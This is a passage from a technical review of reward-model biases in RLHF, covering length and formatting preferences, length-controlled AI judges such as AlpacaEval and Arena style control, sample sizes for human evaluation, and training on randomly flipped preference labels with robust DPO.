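Formatting is harder to use as the only reward, because a policy could fill its answers with headings and bullet points. A preference for formatting is very easy to teach, though. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured this preference in existing data and then deliberately added it to a reward model.

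In votes from LMArena visitors, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and the winners also had more lists, bold text and exclamation marks. Unlike GPT-4, people didn't favor emojis and links. To test reward models directly, the researchers removed one kind of formatting from answers that had it and compared the scores of the two versions. Four of the six open models they tested preferred the version with bold text more than 95% of the time.

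For the injection experiment, they started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted answer was always the preferred one.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
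| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500. So few pairs were enough because, after filtering, they were the only evidence about lists or bold text, and they all agreed. Human labels are less consistent, so a preference that shows up only weakly in them would take longer to learn. Even so, a few hundred well-chosen comparisons should be enough to teach a model what people like about layout, and a developer who pays for 100,000 labels gets little for the rest of the money if the model learns only layout.

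Training policies with these reward models amplified the formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to label new answers, then trained policies on the labeled answers. With DPO, even the reward model trained without bold text or lists made the policy use more of both. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training amplified the bias most. After one round on 20,000 pairs, one such method produced about as much formatting bias as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds increased it.

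### Removing length from the reward

On WebGPT, removing the effect of length made the reward model nearly useless, as would be expected if human labels taught it little besides length. Later experiments with other datasets mostly found that the reward model remained useful.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked chat answers. Their reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices, while a further loss keeps them apart:

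$$\big|\rho(r^{Q},\mathrm{len})\big|-\rho(r^{L},\mathrm{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, $r^Q$ is the quality score and $r^L$ the length score. Minimising this pushes everything related to length into $r^L$, which the developer discards before training the policy. The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out labels fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

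That result is weaker than it looks. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have scored within about four points of the full reward model. The quality score also still favoured longer answers. It was right on 82.4% of the pairs in which people chose the longer answer but on only 45.4% of the others, so it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. A score can be uncorrelated with length across answers to many different prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

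Comparisons of the policies' answers provide stronger evidence. Eight students compared answers of similar length from policies trained on the quality score and policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They preferred the answers from the quality-score policies at all three lengths tested. The study was small, with 60 prompts at each length, but people provided both the labels and the final verdicts. The reward model had evidently learned something from the labels that it couldn't have learned from length alone.

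*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* goes further in removing the effect of length. It alternates between training a small network to predict the reward from length alone and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The small network can learn a curve, which matters because reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct short answers too little or long ones too much.

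The labels were human comparisons from Anthropic's HH. With Qwen2.5-7B, correcting the reward model for length barely changed its overall accuracy, from 70.1% to 69.8%, but raised its accuracy on pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer from 56.9% to 65.7%. By the same calculation as for *ODIN*, the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in about 65% of pairs and the corrected one in about 57%, compared with 58% for people. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected model's choices wrote 174 tokens on average instead of 254. They beat the SFT model 67% of the time, against 62% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and also scored higher on separate tests of conversation and instruction following. With Gemma2-9B the improvement was smaller but in the same direction. On these labels, correcting for length did not reduce quality and probably improved it.

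Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) report more mixed evidence in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways, either changing the length while keeping the content or making the content worse while keeping the length. They began with pairs in which the longer answer had been preferred. When only the length changed, a 3-billion-parameter reward model switched which answer it scored higher often enough to count as length-biased on 47% of these pairs. They then trained new reward models on the rewritten pairs.

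A policy trained on the best of these had a length-adjusted win rate of 37% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Its answers were about half as long. Without the adjustment the difference was small, 32.6% against 28.5%. But the new reward model averaged only 50.6% on RewardBench, essentially chance, and on the benchmark's ordinary chat pairs it fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. It isn't clear how a reward model with these scores produced a better policy. The new labels also came from the rewriting procedure rather than from people's choices, so the gain can't be credited to human labels.

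Kim and colleagues also rebuilt the two-score method on their small model, and the resulting policy did worse than the SFT model. In the bias-fitting experiments, the method did slightly better than an ordinary reward model. How much quality a policy retains seems to depend on the model and data as well as the method.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-score method to formatting by counting bold words and list items instead of tokens. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. Its average score on RewardBench, leaving out pairs that differed in formatting, rose from 84.5% to 85.7%. Deleting every pair that contained formatting removed the bias just as well, but it discarded 57% of the data and the average fell to 78.4%. They tested the corrected reward model only on existing answers and didn't train a policy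 on it.

There are two reasons not to remove the effect of length completely. First, people sometimes want the longer answer, as mentioned in the first section. Second, removing one bias can strengthen another, which is the main concern of *Reward Bias Substitution*. Zhang and colleagues describe an open reward model that other researchers had retrained to correct several biases, though not formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

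### What preference training changes inside a model

Researchers can also find out what training relies on by looking at the model's internal features. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter that could strengthen or weaken features at one layer. The features came from sparse autoencoders, the same kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find readable differences between answers. An automated classifier labeled some features as style (punctuation, lists, markup) and others as alignment (honesty, safety, ethics).

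The adapter learned from UltraFeedback pairs using SimPO, which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. After training, the share of active features that were style features had risen by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. The share that were alignment features had fallen by about half in both.

Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's control over each group and measured how much worse it did on the training loss. Per feature, style mattered 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and about 6 times as much in the larger one. The totals give a less dramatic picture:

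| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss after training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| After training, style control switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| After training, alignment control switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off style control undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model but only 21% in the larger one. A new adapter that couldn't change style features still achieved 70% of the original improvement in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The larger model's original improvement therefore came partly through style, but training could achieve nearly all of it without style.

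The adapters damaged both models, so it is hard to judge whether quality survived. The larger model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, fell from 34.7% before training to 0.2% afterwards, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. Without style features the figures were 5.6% and 19%, which are still very poor. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 4 points in the smaller model and by less than 1 in the larger. The experiment shows that style is an easy way to lower a preference loss. Its labels also came from a reward model, so it does not show how much people's choices depend on style.

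### Evidence from stronger models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the length-only run with a stronger model. The closest recent work instead trains with the learned reward while preventing answers from getting longer.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a strong open reward model. They multiplied each answer's reward by

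$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the sampled answers to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Multiplying works better here than subtracting a penalty. With a subtracted penalty, a policy can raise its score by writing short, bad answers, and in their tests it did. With multiplication, a bad answer has little reward to protect, so being short hardly helps it.

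On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge scores answers to difficult user requests, ordinary training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the length of its answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Corrected training raised the score to 92.8 and left the length almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens. The smaller model's score rose from 66.6 to about 86 with either method, but its answers were 2,374 tokens long after ordinary training and 1,377 after corrected training. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while corrected training raised it to 44.1.

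In these runs, none of the gain required longer answers, unlike in the 2023 result on WebGPT. The newer reward model is much better, and the starting models already wrote more than a thousand tokens per answer on Arena-Hard, so extra length could help less. A length-only reward would probably recover a much smaller fraction of the gain here, but Li and colleagues didn't train with one. Their reward model also didn't reflect human choices alone, since people and AI systems had curated its training data together.

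Current reward models still somewhat favour longer answers. On the answers in RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. An attempt to correct the first model's length bias raised its correlation to 0.44.

Longer output no longer necessarily means that a policy is exploiting a reward model's bias toward length. During RLHF on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from NVIDIA, outputs grew quickly, but most of the growth was in the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The reward model judged only the final answer, so it couldn't have been rewarding the extra reasoning directly. The developers added a bonus for shorter reasoning and shorter answers, but gave it only to high-quality responses.

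## Whether the evaluation favours the same surface features

Every win rate depends on an evaluator, and evaluators can also favour length and formatting. The length-only reward's strong results in 2023 came from AI judges. If those judges favoured long answers, they were partly grading the policy on length, the only thing it had been trained for.

An evaluator that favours longer answers can overstate or understate the value of labels. In an invented example, two evaluators compare each of three policies with the same SFT model. One evaluator ignores length, and the other adds 8 percentage points to the win rate of any policy that writes longer answers than the SFT model.

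| Policy | Win rate, evaluator ignores length | Win rate, evaluator favours length |
|---|---|---|
| Length-only reward (longer answers) | 52% | 60% |
| Labels that reward accuracy (same length) | 60% | 60% |
| Labels that mostly reward length (longer answers) | 53% | 61% |

Suppose the labels reward accuracy. The length-only policy actually recovers 2 of the 10 points, but the biased evaluator puts the recovered fraction at 100%, so the labels seem to add nothing beyond length. If the labels instead mostly reward length, the same evaluator measures a gain of 11 points over the SFT model when the real gain is 3, and it ranks these labels above the ones that reward accuracy.

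### Taking length out of an AI judge's verdict

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with answers from a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Its developers originally did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model builders had a reason to exploit the bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing the prompt was enough to do so. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

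Their correction has two steps. First, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of model $m$ and baseline $b$ to request $x$. The $\theta$ terms capture the overall difference between the models. The middle term captures the effect of length. In it, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function makes very large differences count little more than moderate ones. The last term lets the model's advantage vary with the difficulty of the request, $\gamma_x$.

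Second, they set the length term to zero, leave the other terms as fitted, and average the predicted probabilities over all the requests. The result estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if both answers had been equally long. For example, if the model and difficulty terms add up to 0.2 for a request and the length term adds 0.6, the predicted probability of a win is $\sigma(0.8)=69\%$. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to $\sigma(0.2)=55\%$.

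After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which is consistent with the suspicion that their builders may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase falls just short of conventional significance ($p=0.07$). The AI judge's bias toward length was still probably stronger than the voters'. The Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, and its voters tend to like longer answers, so if the judge had merely shared their taste, removing length should have made the two rankings agree less.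 The correlation doesn't show that the corrected score can separate two policies trained from the same SFT model, since the 38 models differed widely in quality.

In such comparisons, the regression will probably leave some of a policy's length advantage in place if its answers are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount. This is because Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute effects to the model before it attributes them to length. They added the penalty after finding that someone could inflate a model's score by cutting its bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. This raised one score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty, and to 12.2% with it.

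### Style control on human votes

Human evaluators also favour surface features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where people compared answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought.

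Chatbot Arena began correcting for such preferences in August 2024. It already ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation behind it added style to the regression:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\mathrm{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the models' strengths, and $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in answer A. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so a 20-token difference counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but small between answers of 500 and 520. The ranking uses only the $\beta$ terms.

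Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, a difference in length of that size turns an even match into a 56% win rate. The top three models kept their places, but some others moved a long way:

| Rank in Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
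|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value when length was also controlled. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore associated with the greater length of the answers that contain them. The Arena's regression also includes each model's identity, which may explain why its formatting coefficients are small even though Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for Markdown at equal length. If one model formats nearly everything and people like that, the effect can appear in the estimate of the model's strength instead of in the formatting coefficients.

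Arena still includes style control in its ranking, according to its *FAQ*, and the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in the data described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. But Arena returned its search ranking to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects on answers based on web search, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026 Arena also began correcting some votes for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left and models from the same company as the previous answers in the conversation.

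### Biases that people don't share

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, to separate a preference for length, say, from a preference for the content that usually comes with it. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrites the result to remove the exaggeration. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. It covers length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, and takes the majority of three human judgments per pair.

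Four reward models preferred the exaggerated version in just over 60% of cases on average, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but three commercial AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of cases.

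The correlations in the first section, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for trained models, are averages over these five features. For length alone, they were −0.09 for people and +0.67 for trained models. With 100 pairs, −0.09 is indistinguishable from zero, but the gap between people and models is far too large to be noise.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that training reward models amplifies small imbalances in the human labels. This could explain the models' preference for lists, because in a sample of the training data, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. It doesn't explain their preference for length, because the longer answer won only about 46% of the pairs in the sample that differed on that feature. The preference for length may come from the pretrained models on which the reward models were built, or from the way the reward models respond to rewritten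 text. Either way, at least some of the surface bias in a trained policy comes from the reward model and was never in the human labels, so a developer can remove that part without losing anything people asked for.

People can like detail and dislike padding, so these pairs don't contradict the Scale AI votes. The longer answers in these pairs add little new content, whereas those in the Scale AI votes often contained more information.

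The researchers partly corrected the reward models' excess preference for length, jargon and vagueness by adding training pairs in which the losing answer exaggerated these features. This cut the models' preference for the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate, and lowered their RewardBench scores by only about 0.9%. The same method slightly reduced agreement with people on lists, because the models had no excess preference for lists to correct.

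It is less clear how biased current AI judges are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and concludes that the problem has shrunk substantially over two generations of models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a harder test, with 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three judges favoured the longer answer, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. A Claude model scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer that may be noise given so few pairs. Judges that also handle images remain strongly affected, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them even more sensitive to verbosity than to the order of the answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge is neutral, but can check it with a few dozen padded answers.

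### When length control removes real quality

Length control estimates which answer would win if both were equally long. Sometimes that is the wrong comparison. In the candle-wax example from the first section, an answer as short as the losing one would have no room for the trick with the iron. A correction that attributes the longer answer's win to length would discount the content that made that answer useful.

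Length is often a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Preference training may teach a policy to explain its reasoning, which makes its answers longer, which makes people prefer them. Holding length fixed blocks that path, whether the extra words are explanation or padding. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can increase both length and quality, and says that separating the two would require randomised trials.

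*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) shows how much adjusting for length and prompt can change a measured effect. After researchers altered a model's internal representation of empathy, a GPT-4o judge scored its responses 0.40 points lower on one kind of empathy. With the adjustment, the drop was 0.13 and no longer significant. If the judge simply rewarded longer responses, 0.13 is the better estimate, but if the altered model wrote less because it engaged less with the person, the adjustment hides part of the effect. A second scoring model, which didn't reward length, still found a drop after the adjustment, so the effect was probably not just an artefact.

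Two models may have too few answers of similar length to compare. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a team at DatologyAI compared its own model, which uses about 30 tokens per answer, with a Qwen model that uses 1,284. The two length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, and the Qwen model's accuracy was linked to its long reasoning. A regression would still produce a length-adjusted difference, but only by extrapolating to answers that neither model writes.

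When the labels and the evaluation both favour length, it is best to report win rates with and without a length correction, along with the average lengths. If a policy trained on labels beats a length-only policy both ways, the labels have probably taught it something besides length. If it wins only without the correction, someone has to read the answers to find out what the extra words contain. Tests with checkable answers also help, since controlling for length doesn't make a judge good at recognising substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

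### How many human judgments a comparison needs

An unbiased evaluator can still miss a real difference if it makes too few judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models directly. If people prefer one of them with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, the number of judgments needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

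The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. For a true win rate of 56%, $\delta=0.06$ and $n\approx731$. A test with the 300 labels mentioned in the first section would detect the same preference only about 55% of the time.

Halving the margin between two policies quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. The WebGPT win rates of 58% with labels and 56% with length alone imply, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that the policy trained with labels would beat the length-only policy in about 52% of direct comparisons. Confirming that would take nearly 6,600 judgments. With 500, the chance of detecting it is about 14%. Comparing each policy with the SFT model, as the original experiment did, would take around 26,000 independent judgments in total. An inconclusive result from a few hundred prompts is therefore very weak evidence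 that labels add nothing.

These figures are a best case, because Lee discards ties, which are most common when two models are close. Choosing prompts carefully rarely helps either if the difference is small on every kind of prompt. A curated set can make the difference larger, but the result then applies only to that set. For comparison, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. In a head-to-head between two models, that many votes would be enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 55%.

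Controlling for length requires even more judgments, because the data must separate the effect of the policy from the effect of its longer answers. If the average length difference between two policies' answers equals the standard deviation of that difference, the corrected comparison needs roughly twice as many judgments. For a 56% win rate at equal length, that means about 1,500 instead of 731.

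## Training on noisy and random preference labels

Researchers can also learn what preference labels contribute by reversing a random share of them, so that the rejected answer counts as the chosen one. The share they reverse is called the flip rate. They then train as usual and see how much worse the model gets. Random errors largely cancel out, so the labels could be informative even if reversing 30% of them hardly changes the result.

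### Random flips weaken the signal without reversing it

Take a group of similar pairs and score each label $+1$ if answer A won and $-1$ if answer B won. Let $m$ be the average score. If A wins 75% of the time, for example, $m=0.75-0.25=0.5$. Reversing a label changes its sign, so with a flip rate of $e$ the expected average becomes

$$(1-e)\,m+e\,(-m)=(1-2e)\,m$$

The average shrinks but keeps its sign as long as $e$ is below 50%. For example, flipping 20% of labels that are 75% accurate lowers their accuracy to 65%, since $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65$. Their margin over chance falls from 25 points to 15, so they still favour the better answer.

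Someone who knows the flip rate can recover $m$ by dividing the observed average by $1-2e$, but this also magnifies the random error. For closely matched answers, the average of $n$ labels has a variance of about $1/n$. After the division, the variance is about $1/\big(n(1-2e)^2\big)$. Matching the precision of $n$ unflipped labels therefore takes about

$$n_e\approx\frac{n}{(1-2e)^2}$$

labels.

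| Flip rate | Signal left | Pairs needed for equal precision | Accuracy of labels that were 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many | 70% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 65% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times | 60% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 55% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 52.5% |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 50% |

These multiples are slightly too low when people have a clear preference. If A wins 75% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the number of labels needed by 3.4, not 2.8.

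By the same formula, 100,000 pairs with 40% of their labels flipped are worth about 4,000 unflipped pairs. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to change a model's style, so a model could plausibly learn something similar from the noisy dataset. A model that still improves at a high flip rate may have had far more labels than it needed, with many of them redundant.

Reversing uninformative labels would make no difference at any flip rate, but if the labels are redundant, the damage should be slight at first and then grow quickly as the flip rate approaches 50%.

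### Win rates under random flips

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports this pattern on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The researchers used DPO to train a T5 model with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers corrupted these labels for training, then used the same reward model to judge the trained policies against the SFT model.

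Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Policies trained with 45% of the labels wrong still beat the SFT model more than half the time, while those trained on fully random labels won less than half the time. This suggests that the labels mattered, but that there were many more of them than training required.

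Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: flipping labels at random, making errors more likely when two answers had similar scores, and adding random noise to the scores themselves. At equal error rates, all three did about the same damage.

The experiment treated a reward model's preferences as correct, so its labels were unusually clean before the flips, whereas human labels already contain errors. If a share $e_0$ of the labels are wrong, the signal left after flipping a share $e$ of them is $(1-2e_0)(1-2e)$. Flipping 40% of human labels that are 75% accurate leaves them 55% accurate, the same as flipping 45% of perfect labels. The experiment's result at 45% is therefore closer to what 40% flips would do to typical human labels.

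In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in existing preference datasets and used GPT-5 as the judge. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's HH beat its SFT model 85.4% of the time with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. On summaries, the win rates were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. With 40% flipped, the helpfulness model kept 56% of its original margin above a 50% win rate and the summary model kept 27%, although only 20% of the signal was left.

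Flipping labels looks more damaging when the comparison is with a policy trained on the original labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO with flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons against DPO with the original labels at a flip rate of 10%, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. A reward model judged the answers.

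These results are consistent with the ones from HH. By the Bradley-Terry formula, if two policies beat the same SFT model 80.4% and 85.4% of the time, the first should beat the second about 41% of the time. Luo and colleagues directly measured 41.7% at the same flip rate of 20%, though with a different model and dataset. A policy trained on flipped labels can lose clearly to one trained without them and still be much better than the SFT model.

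### Correcting the loss for flips

Flipped labels also bias ordinary DPO, in addition to making it less precise. DPO fits the observed choices, and flips make people's preferences look weaker than they are. If people choose A 90% of the time, A wins only 74% of the labels after 20% are flipped. DPO would converge to 74% even with unlimited data.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) remove this bias with a different loss:

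$$\hat{\mathcal L}_e=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)-e\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the label as recorded, and $\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss if the label were reversed. At a flip rate of 20%, the robust DPO loss is 1.33 times the first minus 0.33 times the second.

To see why this works, let $C$ be the loss under the correct label and $W$ the loss under the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-e$, so the expected value of the numerator is

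$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)C-eW\big]+e\big[(1-e)W-eC\big]=(1-2e)\,C$$

The $W$ terms cancel, and dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $C$. So, on average, robust DPO minimises the loss that the unflipped labels would have given.

The correction doesn't restore the lost precision. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, an error bound that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$. Keeping the bound the same therefore takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, the same multiple as in the simple averaging argument. The correction also enlarges the wrong-direction update from each flipped label, and it works only because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

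One experiment compared ordinary and robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided both the labels and the final scores. DPO on the original labels scored 0.99 out of 1. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO fell to 0.72 partway through training and ended at 0.88, while robust DPO stayed at 0.99. At that flip rate, the 10,000 training pairs were equivalent to only about 400 unflipped ones, but a positive tone is easy to learn.

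On the broader UltraFeedback task, the correction helped less as the noise increased. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, robust DPO was given the true flip rate:

| Win rate against DPO with the original labels | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 85% | 59% | 35% |
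| Unflipped pairs of equal worth | 12,700 | 7,100 | 3,200 |

The falling share is consistent with a correction that removes bias but does not make up for the shortage of information. A direct test would compare these policies with policies trained with DPO on 12,700, 7,100 and 3,200 unflipped pairs.

Developers also rarely know the flip rate of real labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing a value by cross-validation, which means trying several and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

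### Why accuracy holds up better than win rate

Reward models seem to tolerate noisy labels well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each dataset. On held-out pairs, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy they reached with the original labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin call the datasets extremely noise invariant.

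Those percentages understate how much accuracy the reward models lost, because random guessing also gets half the pairs right. Suppose a reward model is right 70% of the time with the original labels, as several reward models trained on HH were. Random guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. A reward model that keeps 90% is right 63% of the time and has lost about a third of its margin over chance. The lowest figure, 79%, came from a Llama-2 model trained on HH. If its original accuracy was also around 70%, it lost roughly three quarters of its margin.

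Shen and colleagues found out why accuracy is still higher than the lost signal alone would suggest. As they flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly didn't cross it. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so a reward model that gives the better answer a 90% chance and one that gives it a 58% chance are equally accurate on that pair.

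A policy trained with DPO is also affected by the size of the gap between two answers' DPO scores, which at the ideal solution equals the log-odds of the choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a 90% preference, the gap is 2.2. After 20% flips the preference looks like 74% and the gap is 1.05, and after 40% flips it looks like 58% and the gap is 0.32. The ranking is unchanged, but with 40% flips the policy moves only about a seventh as far from the SFT model as it would with clean labels, so it should win less often. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty didn't help with noisy labels and sometimes hurt, perhaps because the flips were already keeping the policy close to the SFT model.

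As explained in the first section, DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks contrary to the label. Once the policy has learned the general pattern, flipped pairs are overrepresented among these, and further training can make the policy memorise the wrong labels.

If the shrinking gaps are an important part of the problem, flipped labels should do less harm to a method that uses only the ranking. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested such a method as well as training policies with DPO. They trained reward models on the same data, had the SFT model write 20 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would not change which answer the reward model picks.

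| Win rate against the SFT model | Original labels | 20% flips | 40% flips | Gain kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HH: DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 56% |
| Llama 3B, HH: best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 66% |
| Llama 3B, summaries: DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 27% |
| Llama 3B, summaries: best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 65% |
| Qwen 1.7B, HH: DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 32% |
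| Qwen 1.7B, HH: best of 20 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | none |
| Qwen 1.7B, summaries: DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 19% |
| Qwen 1.7B, summaries: best of 20 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 42% |

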